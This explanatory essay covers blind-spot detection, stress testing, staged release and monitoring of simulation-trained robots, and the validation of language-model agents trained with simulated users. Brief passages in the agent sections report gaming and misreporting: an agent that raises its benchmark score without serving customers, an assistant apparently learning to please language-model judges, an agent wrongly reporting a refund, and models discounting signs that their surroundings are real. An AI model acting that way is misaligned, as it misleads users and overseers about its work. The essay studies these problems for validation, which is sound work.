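*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car trained in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. When the car meets an ambulance on a real road, it perceives it as another large vehicle and confidently keeps driving instead of pulling over.

Their formal definition starts from the fact that several real situations can look identical to the agent. Let s be a situation as the agent perceives it, and π(s) the action that its policy chooses there. Let A(r, a) be 1 if action a is unacceptable in the real situation r, and 0 if it is acceptable. Then s is a blind spot if

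A(r, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real situation r that looks like s.

More training in the simulator can't remove such a blind spot, because the simulator contains only the ordinary vehicle, for which driving on is correct. Even real training data would not be enough if the agent can't tell the two situations apart. If it learned to pull over for everything that looks like an ambulance, it would also pull over for delivery vans. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave the policy unchanged and train a second model to predict where the policy is likely to go wrong, so that the agent can ask for help there.

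### Learning when to ask

Their method has five steps:

1. Collect feedback from a helper who can see the full situation. The helper either corrects the agent as it acts, or demonstrates the task while the agent notes where it would have acted differently.
2. Combine all the labels for each perceived situation into one estimate of whether it is a blind spot.
3. Train a classifier to extend these estimates to situations without labels. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier could do well by calling everything safe. To prevent this, repeat the blind-spot examples until both classes are equally common.
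4. Calibrate the classifier on 30% of the data, held back for this purpose, by choosing the probability threshold at which it flags the right share of situations.
5. In use, ask the helper what to do whenever the predicted probability is above the threshold.

Step 2 is necessary because the labels conflict. A correction proves that the situation is a blind spot, but an acceptable action is only weak evidence against one, since the hazard may have been absent that time. Demonstrations add a second kind of noise, because the agent and the helper may choose different actions that are both acceptable.

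Ramakrishnan and colleagues handle this with an algorithm called expectation maximisation. It first estimates whether each situation is a blind spot from the average of its labels. From these estimates it calculates how common blind spots are and how often safe and unsafe situations produce each label. It then uses those rates to revise the estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

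A calculation shows what the algorithm has to infer. Suppose 5% of situations are blind spots and the helper never objects in a safe one. If the hazard is present one time in five, ten acceptable labels in a row lower the probability of a blind spot from 5% to 0.6%. If the hazard is present one time in a hundred, they lower it only to 4.5%.

The definition sets the threshold for a blind spot at one bad case, and almost any view of a real road could conceal some hazard. Even a perfect detector might therefore trigger requests for help all the time. To decide whether a request is worthwhile, a developer needs the probability of an error on that occasion, which can be far lower than the probability that the situation is a blind spot.

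### Two games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple games, using an altered version of each as the "real" world. In Catcher, the agent learns to move a paddle under falling fruit. In the altered version, some of the fruit is bad, and the agent loses 100 points when it is right under a bad one, but it can't see which fruit is bad. In Flappy Bird, the agent learns to fly high and swoop down between pipes. In the altered version, it loses 100 points if it flies high near certain copper pipes, but it can't see what a pipe is made of.

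A program played the helper. The strict version accepted only the best action, while the lenient version rejected only serious mistakes. The table gives F1 scores for Catcher. An F1 score combines the share of flagged situations that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the model flags, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Feedback | Catcher, F1 in unseen situations, strict helper | Catcher, F1 in unseen situations, lenient helper | Flappy Bird score, lenient helper | Flappy Bird, share of moves on which the agent asked |
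|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of randomly chosen situations | 0.994 | 0.700 | – | – |
| Demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, with each disagreement reviewed | 0.453 | 0.152 | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 | −125 | 14% |
| None, never asks | – | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, always asks | – | – | 13 | 100% |

Feedback at random moments worked best in Catcher, but people don't give feedback that way. Each realistic kind of feedback has its own bias. A skilled demonstrator moves away from bad fruit early, so the agent gets no labels for places near the fruit, where its own policy would take it. Corrections follow the agent's own path, so they cover more of the dangerous places.

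Reviewing the demonstrations made the agent less safe with the lenient helper. Many disagreements were harmless, and once the agent learned this, it stopped asking about them and went on into places where it had no labels. Training on the unreviewed demonstrations had made it overcautious, which kept it safer.

With corrections from the lenient helper, the Flappy Bird agent asked for help on only 14% of moves but closed 58% of the gap in score between never asking and always asking. That is a large improvement for so little help, but the agent's score of −125 means that it was still making mistakes that lost it many points. With the strict helper, the three kinds of feedback gave scores between −147 and −198, compared with −319 for an agent that never asked.

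Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, reduced both biases. A correction steers the agent away from danger, so the agent never gets labels from the places it was heading for. They estimated where it would have gone next and marked those places as unacceptable too. This brought the Flappy Bird score closer to that of an agent that always asks. Adding some corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations also helped in both games.

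### The hazard has to leave a visible trace

The method assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent can perceive. The agent may be unable to recognise an ambulance, but if ambulances tend to be large and white, it can learn to ask for help near large white vehicles. The method offers less protection when the correlation is weak. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) discusses a feature that picks out only 30% of ambulances. The agent could then hand over control for those, but it would still drive past the other 70%.

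The growth curve doesn't reveal the R0 network's error, so a blind-spot model could only flag every outbreak with the same curve or none of them.

The 2019 study also dropped the assumption that the helper is always right. On a simulated three-lane highway, the agent had never encountered ambulances, and the simulated human drove badly near trucks. The researchers trained one model to predict each driver's blind spots and gave control to the driver with the lower predicted risk. This method did about as well as the best possible handover rule, but it does not cover situations that are blind spots for both drivers.

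They also made the trees green in the simulator and red on the road, a harmless difference. A version of the method that used every available feature treated the red trees as a warning and always gave the human control. Input checks can raise the same kind of false alarm. The full method avoided this by adding only features that helped predict what the human did.

### Human helpers and a real robot

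In all three studies the helper was a program, and the 2020 article leaves real users, robots and driving to future work. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) has since examined how people intervene. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, in 24 training runs. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, largely regardless of how good its latest action was, and their corrections were often worse than the actions of a well-trained policy.

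Delayed corrections weaken the assumption that a correction marks the faulty action. If a person steps in two seconds late, the method labels the later situation as a blind spot and the original mistake as acceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had expected slow human reflexes to cause this kind of problem.

*TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test on hardware. The researchers trained policies in simulation for four furniture-assembly skills, then had an operator watch the real robot arm and take over when it got stuck or made a mistake. They used 227 recorded runs with 1,043 corrections to train a network to make the corrections and a gate to control when to apply them. The robot then succeeded in 81% of 80 trials, 20 per skill, compared with 82% when a person decided when to apply the learned corrections, a difference of one trial.

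A model can learn from corrections to recognize when a simulation-trained policy needs help, at least for problems that come up often. The gate had seen hundreds of examples of such problems. Even so, the robot failed to insert a part in 11 of 20 trials, and the gate would have had no corrections to learn from for a hazard that never occurred during the recorded runs.

### Why clean trials reassure slowly

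If a hazard is present in 1% of cases and the cases are independent, the probability that 100 trials never include it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To exclude a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a validator needs at least 299 trials without a failure, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05.

| Share of cases with the hazard | Chance that 100 trials miss it | Clean trials needed to exclude it at 95% confidence |
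|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 trials with no failures, or 473 if one fails. For other failure rates, the number of trials needed with no failures is roughly three divided by the rate. The trials must be a random sample of the conditions in which the policy will be used. Strictly, any change to the policy also restarts the count.

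Simulated trials are cheap enough to run by the million, but they count only towards failures that the simulator can produce.

### Searching for likely failures

When failures are rare, a search can find them much faster than random trials. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe in detail, uses reinforcement learning to make a system fail in a simulator. The search algorithm controls the disturbances, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles, and each disturbance has a probability. Over one simulated run the algorithm earns

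Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if the system fails, or Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if it doesn't,

where xₜ is the disturbance at time t, sₜ the state of the simulation, R a bonus for causing a failure and d the distance by which the system avoided one. The penalty d guides the search towards near misses. The sum of logarithms is higher for more probable disturbances, so the algorithm prefers plausible failures to freak ones. Without it, the search could always "succeed" by having an oncoming car swerve into the tested one at the last moment.

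Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a path to a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft ones. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none when given the same computing time as the search. These shares are not accident rates, because the encounters started from dangerous positions and the algorithm was searching for near-collisions.

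In some of the three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two and an instruction to fly at the same climb rate, so they drew closer without separating in height. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem and was working on it, but the search found it without any information about how the system worked inside.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. This limit applies to each failure path separately, and only if the search has found the most likely one. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a billion but there are a million failure paths, the total probability of failure could be as high as one in a thousand.

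The larger limitation is that the search can use only what the simulator contains. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, the sensors had no noise, and every pilot complied fully, exactly five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after each later one. No search in that simulator could find a crash caused by a pilot ignoring an instruction. Omissions can also make some failures more likely in the simulator than in reality. The simulator had no traffic alerts, which tell real pilots about nearby aircraft well before the first instruction, so it probably made sudden swerves towards another aircraft too common.

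A variant in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses experts' knowledge of critical states to guide the search. This can save time, but the critical states still have to exist in the simulator.

### Checking the failures outside

A failure found in simulation may be a defect in the system or a quirk of the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reruns each failing test in three simulators and treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all of them. This removes many failures caused by quirks, but it can also discard real defects. If only one of the three simulators models wet roads, a failure caused by a wet road will occur only in that simulator and be discarded.

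Rerunning simulated failures on hardware helps show what the simulator left out. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers took two failures found in simulation to a test track and did eight runs with a real car. Five runs were unsafe, and one ended in a collision with the test pedestrian after the car braked and then repeatedly inched forward. The simulator was less reliable at predicting distances. In a test that was safe in simulation, with a closest approach of 5.85 metres, the real car came within 1.94 metres. In another test, the closest approach ranged from 3 to 14 metres between runs, so a single track run would have been a poor check.

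*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports a similar exercise with small drones. Field tests reproduced four of six simulated faults. The other two involved the failsafe and the geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area. In both cases, the simulator behaved differently from the real aircraft. These mismatches are also useful because they identify parts of the simulator that deserve less trust when simulated tests find no faults.

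### Looking beyond the simulator

A validator has to look outside the simulator to find hazards it can't represent, and incident records are a good source. For each accident, near miss or complaint, the validator asks which objects and mechanisms the simulator would need to reproduce it. An accident report that mentions a siren, for example, would show the validator that the simulator has no ambulances. The contact-tracing records from the Ebola epidemic, discussed earlier, similarly revealed that infection from the dead had been left out. Records are least useful for new technologies and for hazards that people avoid so well that they rarely cause an incident.

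Experts can add to the list by naming what the simulator leaves out. Its developers are the obvious people to ask, and for an epidemic model, the omissions that Reservoir's developers published are a good start. People who work in the setting may notice other things, such as a cleaner who knows when the warehouse floor is wet or a nurse who knows when a ward stops accepting patients.

A list of missing mechanisms soon becomes too long to act on. A validator can rank them by adding each one to the simulator in a crude form and running the existing model without retraining it. For the influenza forecaster, the validator could cap simulated admissions when hospitals are full, feed the capped series to the network, and check whether its probability still crosses the 10% threshold in the right weeks. If the decision changes under a plausible cap, the mechanism needs proper modelling and real data.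 Otherwise the validator can move on, though two omissions that are harmless separately may still do harm together.

A validator can also trace a prediction back to the simulations that influenced it. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a robot's success or failure in use. Its examples are demonstrations, but the idea also applies to simulated runs. Tracing can reveal a missing mechanism through the examples that turn up in its place. If the examples behind the car's decision to pass an ambulance all show ordinary vans, this suggests that the simulator left out ambulances.

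A simpler version is to look up the simulated cases most similar to the real one. For the R0 network, the 100 simulated outbreaks closest to the real growth curve would all have an infectious period of exactly 5 days. An epidemiologist who knew that patients stayed infectious for about 10 days would see the error immediately. This works only if the developers stored the settings of every run and someone who knows the disease looks at them.

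### Releasing the model in stages

These checks will miss some omissions, so the first months of use should also be a test. In the first stage, the model receives real inputs and records what it would do, while the existing system or a person makes the decisions. This is nearly a full test for a forecaster, because its forecasts would seldom affect the outcome within a week or two. It is a weaker test for a robot or a car, because the model's choices don't affect what it encounters next, and each disagreement with the human driver is as ambiguous as those in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' demonstrations.

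The model can then take control under limited conditions, for example at low speed, in daylight, or in one building with a supervisor. The limits should follow from the earlier tests and the list of omissions, so a robot that nobody has tested on wet floors should stay off them.

Boston Dynamics tested a new control policy in stages for Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects factories and other industrial sites. With its existing controller, Spot already averaged hundreds of hours between falls. According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, engineers trained the new policy in more than a million simulations and combined it with part of the existing controller. They first tested it in simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty, such as ever more slippery floors, and in hundreds of others that the old controller handled well, to check that Spot's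 performance hadn't worsened. They then ran it on an internal fleet that operates day and night, for more than 2,000 robot-hours a week, on stairs, on various floors and in simulated weather. Customers received the policy in a software update after thousands of hours of simulated and real running. The company reports that Spot now falls less often, even on very slick surfaces.

When a robot in the internal fleet fell, engineers recreated the fall in simulation if the simulator's physics allowed it, and added it to the training or test scenarios. This repairs known weaknesses efficiently, but it leaves out the most informative falls, which are the ones the simulator can't reproduce. Those falls are strong evidence that the simulator is missing a mechanism, and developers should list them separately.

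The size of the fleet determines what differences it can detect. If the old controller fell once every 500 hours, a fleet running 2,000 hours a week would record about four falls a week, and a policy that halved the rate would reduce that to two. One week of data can't distinguish them, but ten weeks, with about 40 falls against 20, usually can.

### Monitors and rules for withdrawal

During use, a monitor can warn of a failure before it happens. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy's choice of action is also uncertain. This combination predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm when either sign appears catches more failures, and sooner, but interrupts more successful runs. That trade-off suits robots that could injure someone.

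Even a good monitor produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of runs fail, and the monitor flags 91% of the failed runs and 5% of the successful ones. Only 27% of its alarms will precede a failure, and supervisors may start to ignore the alarms.

Both warning signs can also be absent in a blind spot. When the car meets an ambulance, its input resembles an ordinary vehicle and its confidence in its action is high. A second monitor therefore has to track results, such as near misses, hard braking and human takeovers. Likewise, in the thesis on deployment-time reliability, combining fast checks for inconsistent behaviour with slower checks on task progress allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than any single monitor.

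Developers should decide before release which results will make them withdraw the model, because afterwards they will be tempted to explain each failure away. For the fleet with four expected falls a week, the rule might be to withdraw the policy after nine or more falls in one week. If the true rate hasn't changed, this happens by chance in about 2% of weeks. If the rate has doubled, it happens in 41% of weeks, so the developers will probably withdraw the policy within two weeks. If a failure could kill someone, they should withdraw the model after one occurrence.

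A repaired simulator needs testing again, and so does the policy trained in it. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), researchers measured the difference between real and simulated robot data, then adjusted the parameters that were hard to measure directly to reduce it. The policies they trained afterwards ran the robot at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times the default controller's top speed. Those speeds put the robot in states that no slower policy had visited, so a clean record from the old policy is weak evidence that the new one will work.

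After each such change, developers should rerun the earlier tests, including every recorded failure, and return to limited conditions before a full release. They should also keep some incidents out of training to use as an independent test.

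## Validating agents trained with simulated people

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by exchanging messages and using software tools. Developers increasingly train and test these agents with simulated people, usually played by a second language model, because real conversations are slow and expensive to collect. If the simulated people differ from real ones, an agent can do well in simulation and still handle real customers or students badly.

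### How the simulations work

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, is typical. A language model plays the customer and receives a private instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent sees only the customer's messages. It can look up and change records in a simulated database, and it has to follow the company's written policies. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the one state that the task's designers defined as correct, and whether the agent gave the customer all the required information. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

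To train an agent, developers run many simulated conversations and score each one, either with a rule like this or by having another language model judge it. Reinforcement learning then makes the replies from high-scoring conversations more likely. Some training environments cover other jobs, such as travel planning. A synthetic workplace can combine software, documents and simulated colleagues.

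A validator can check the software fairly easily by sending the same command to the simulated booking system and to a test copy of the real one, then comparing the resulting records. What developers tell an agent about its surroundings can also matter. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that models told they were in a simulation discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

### Why people are harder to check than physics

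Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, treat the user as the equivalent of physics in a robot simulator, because the user's reaction determines what the agent faces next. But two customers can react differently to the same message, so a mismatch in one conversation is weak evidence that the simulator is inaccurate, and a validator has to compare many conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) does this by extracting the task from each real conversation, giving the simulator the same task, and comparing the simulated conversations with the real ones on eight dimensions, including length, emotion and knowledge.

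A recorded conversation also shows only how a person reacted to the reply they got. An engineer can't then test a different reply under the same conditions, as they could by returning a toy to its starting position and trying another grip, because the person remembers the first attempt. Training makes this problem worse because the agent's replies become less like those in any recording.

Simulated users are also biased, because companies train language models to be helpful and clear, and a model that plays a customer tends to keep those traits. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) generated simulated customers with varied traits, such as impatience or reluctance to share information. In a blind test, annotators judged these customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator. Lifelike text is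 not enough, however, because simulated customers also need to react to a different agent as people would. The annotators read finished conversations, so the test doesn't show whether they would.

### Comparing 31 simulators with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. They recruited 451 adults online, in three separate groups that each covered every task. An agent based on GPT-5.2 served these people, then served 31 simulated customers on the same tasks.

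The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models playing the customer made the tasks easier than people did. Four models built to imitate users or human conversation made the tasks harder, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor instruction-following rather than realism. A simulator that is too cooperative and also follows its script poorly could therefore match the human success rate, because the two errors offset each other.

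The table shows the share of messages with each feature when GPT-4o played the customer.

| Feature of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their details at the start. A real person might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date. An agent trained on these conversations gets little practice asking for missing details.

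Zhou and colleagues score the similarity of each feature as 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H), where M is the simulator's average and H is the human average. For polite wording, the similarity is 48%. They combine these scores with measures of task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Because the formula compares only averages, similarity can be high even when simulated customers vary too little. If every simulated customer were polite in exactly 15.3% of messages, the human average, the similarity would be 100%, even though some real customers are curt and others effusive.

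The gap may be larger with newer models. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when recent models from leading companies play the customer. It compares these with the same 63.6% for people, but attributes that figure to an agent based on GPT-5.5, whereas Zhou and colleagues' participants talked to GPT-5.2. If the simulated customers talked to GPT-5.5, some of the difference comes from a better agent rather than easier customers.

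The human result has a weakness too, because the participants were acting. They pursued a goal from a script, and a participant who misread it could make a correct agent fail the test. Real customers can be vague or change their minds, but they have no script to misread. The human success rate may therefore underestimate how well the agent would do with real customers.

### When the score and the customer disagree

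Simulated customers often rate the agent as well as talk to it. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate conversations that people had also rated. It overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and the overall quality by 18%. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's.

The benchmark's rule was a poor match for customers' judgments. Customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the rule to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Combined with the rule's 63.6% pass rate, these figures imply that its results matched customers' judgments in about 53% of conversations, slightly less than the roughly 55% expected by chance at the same pass rates.

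Both the customer's verdict and the rule's can be wrong. A customer can't see the database, and may believe an agent that wrongly reports a refund. The rule accepts only one final state, even if another would have satisfied the customer. It also can't distinguish an agent that completed a request from one that correctly refused it. An agent trained on this rule could improve its score without serving customers any better.

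### Different simulators, countries and dialects

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer. An agent based on GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake this 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

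They then recruited people aged 18 to 34 in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four tasks from a set of 18. The set contained three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between simulated and human success at each level.

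| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate differed by a statistically significant amount between the two American dialects, but not between countries. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55 the gap was 19 percentage points, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

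Some of the calibration error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task that the agent fails in all five simulated runs can still have a true success rate above zero. If true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the agent would succeed at such tasks about 14% of the time in further runs with the same simulator. The calibration error would then be about 9 points even if simulated customers behaved exactly like people. This doesn't explain the differences between groups, since all the groups drew on the same 18 tasks.

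The causes of failure also differed between simulated and human users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with each. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and the user alone for 40.0%, compared with 24.5% and 62.2% for human users. Developers who studied only simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes in carrying out clear requests, and could neglect how it handles misunderstandings.

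### Does training on simulated people help with real ones?

As with robots, a simulator that ranks agents correctly may still train them poorly. An agent trained on overly cooperative simulated customers may learn to depend on people volunteering all the information it needs. Unrealistically difficult customers would give a poor estimate of how often the agent succeeds with real ones, but might train a more robust agent.

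Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small language model on different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One simulator was a general-purpose model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks for at least five turns, choosing at each turn between replies from two assistants. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 given by language-model judges. Neither assistant had trained with the "unseen simulator", which the researchers had fine-tuned on later conversations.

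| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with unseen simulator | Preferred by people over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained on role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained on fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training the assistant on the role-playing simulator raised its score in that simulator by 20 points but had no detectable benefit with people. Training it on the fine-tuned simulator had a modest benefit with people (95% interval: 54.3% to 61.8%). In an automated test based on real conversations, enlarging the fine-tuned simulator significantly improved the assistant, but using a larger model as the role-player did not.

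The held-out simulator correctly predicted which trained assistant people would prefer. But it also indicated a 12-point gain from training on the role-playing simulator, while people noticed no improvement. The assistant may have learned to please language-model judges, or the results may differ because people tested the assistant only on writing, while the simulated conversations covered many topics. A test in a held-out simulator is therefore useful for rejecting an agent, but it can't replace a test with people.

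Chopra and colleagues compared two customer-service agents, one trained on conversations with the standard simulator and the other on a mixture that included their varied simulated customers. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second agent completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the first. It also took unwanted actions less often (10.2% against 18.6%). If each agent had about 120 chats, the standard error of the difference in success is about 6 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. An analysis that compared the agents task by task found a larger effect. Both agents had trained in simulation, so the study doesn't measure how much either gained over an untrained agent. A language model also suggested directions and behaviour to the participants during the chats, which may have made them act more like simulated customers.

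Other studies have found that agents trained with simulated people can help real people. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) had 201 people try an assistant trained on simulated conversations. Its users spent 10.4% less time than people who used the original model, and 63.8% found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the original. Suh and colleagues list this system among those trained with role-playing simulators, so such training can be useful. However, their study and *CollabLLM* used different models and asked people different questions. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that human tests also confirmed the gains from UserRL, a set of training environments with simulated users. In *CollabBench* (2026), 15 people finished shared tasks in fewer steps with trained agents.

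Phan and colleagues trained their own simulator on human conversations and on people's reports of what they were thinking. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 across nine simulators they hadn't trained with, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They had the advantage on all nine, but Suh and colleagues' experiment shows why this isn't yet evidence that they would do better with people.

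### Simulated students

Tutoring is a harder case because the aim is to change what the student knows. A tutor that gives away the answer can get a correct reply without teaching anything, and a simulated student may already know the answer.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee et al., 2026) compared simulated students with real ones in about 2,000 online mathematics conversations. At each turn, the simulator saw the conversation so far and wrote the student's next message. When the real student had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions made the same mistake only 2.2% of the time, and the best fine-tuned model did so 8.2% of the time. Even when GPT-4.1 was given a summary of the student's behaviour in that same conversation, it reproduced the mistake only 18.7% of the time.

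Matching the exact mistake is a strict test, since a real student might make a different mistake on another day. But the models that relied on instructions alone answered correctly too often. This slightly raised their score for predicting whether a student would answer correctly, because most real answers were correct. A validator who used only that score would have chosen the simulators that gave a tutor the least practice with misconceptions.

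Students' reactions to help are even harder to validate. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulated student on a real learner's records and tests it on records held out from training. Its separate score for responding to guidance measures whether the simulated student reaches the correct answer, which the real student might not have done. Checking how real students respond would require giving them the same guidance.

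*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors. Fourteen used simulated students, ten measured learning in real people, and only one tested whether learning lasted or transferred to new material. The review also describes a five-month trial in high schools, where adapting the sequence of exercises to each student improved results on a final exam taken without help. The trial shows that developers can measure real learning over months, though it is evidence for adaptive sequencing rather than for simulated students.

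### A validation procedure

These studies suggest a procedure for an agent trained or tested on simulated people:

1. State the intended use, including which users and tasks it covers.
2. Hold out a whole simulator family, with a different underlying model and different training data, and use a different judge too.
3. Recruit people for a sample of the same tasks, easy and hard, with the same version of the agent. Where possible, let them pursue goals of their own. If human conversations are also needed to improve the simulator, collect those from other people.
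4. Compare behaviour, success rates and ratings separately, including how much users differ from one another. Check whether people and simulators rank the agents in the same order. The method described earlier for correcting simulated averages with paired trials can then combine the two kinds of result.
5. Report results by dialect, age, experience and any other characteristic that could affect the conversation. Detecting a gap like the one between 50.6% and 39.4% with 80% probability takes about 300 independent conversations per group, and more if each person has several.
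6. Have people judge a sample of passes and failures with both the conversation and the final records in front of them. If they often disagree with the scoring rule, correct it before using it for training.
7. Compare the trained agent with the original in a blind test with people. For a tutor, measure what students can do later without help.

### Is the gap small in mathematics and programming?

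In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) uses the sim-to-real gap to explain why AI has advanced faster in some professions than in others. A robot can learn to walk in simulation because the floor hardly responds to it, but hammering depends on forces that are hard to simulate. Lee argues that mathematics and programming are like walking. Programming languages have exact rules, and Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, applies the same standard in training and in use. Most office work involves other people, whom Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt many other professions in 2027 or 2028.

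The argument is strongest for mathematical proof, where training uses a real proof checker. Lee notes that AI systems have solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics this year. Suh and colleagues' results also fit the argument. On tasks from real conversations, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained on the role-playing simulator, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. The choice of simulated user therefore mattered little for those two subjects, but the results don't measure how well skills learned in a coding environment carry over to real software projects.

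Programming also involves people when the programmer has to ask what the software should do. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), coding agents did significantly worse when they could not talk to a simulated user after the first message. Chopra and colleagues compared the standard simulated users in a coding benchmark with real developers. On their measure of similarity to average human behaviour, the simulated users scored 41.8% and the real developers 75.9%. The small gap that Lee describes therefore applies more to whether code runs correctly than to whether it does what the user wanted.

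"Almost impossible" seems too strong for simulated people, since training on simulators built from human conversations has produced some real gains. Those gains are modest and come mostly from short writing or customer-service tasks, so they are weak evidence about a lawyer's negotiation or a teacher's year with a class. To test Lee's claim directly, researchers could train agents in simulation for both kinds of work, then compare how much of each improvement remains on real projects and with real clients.
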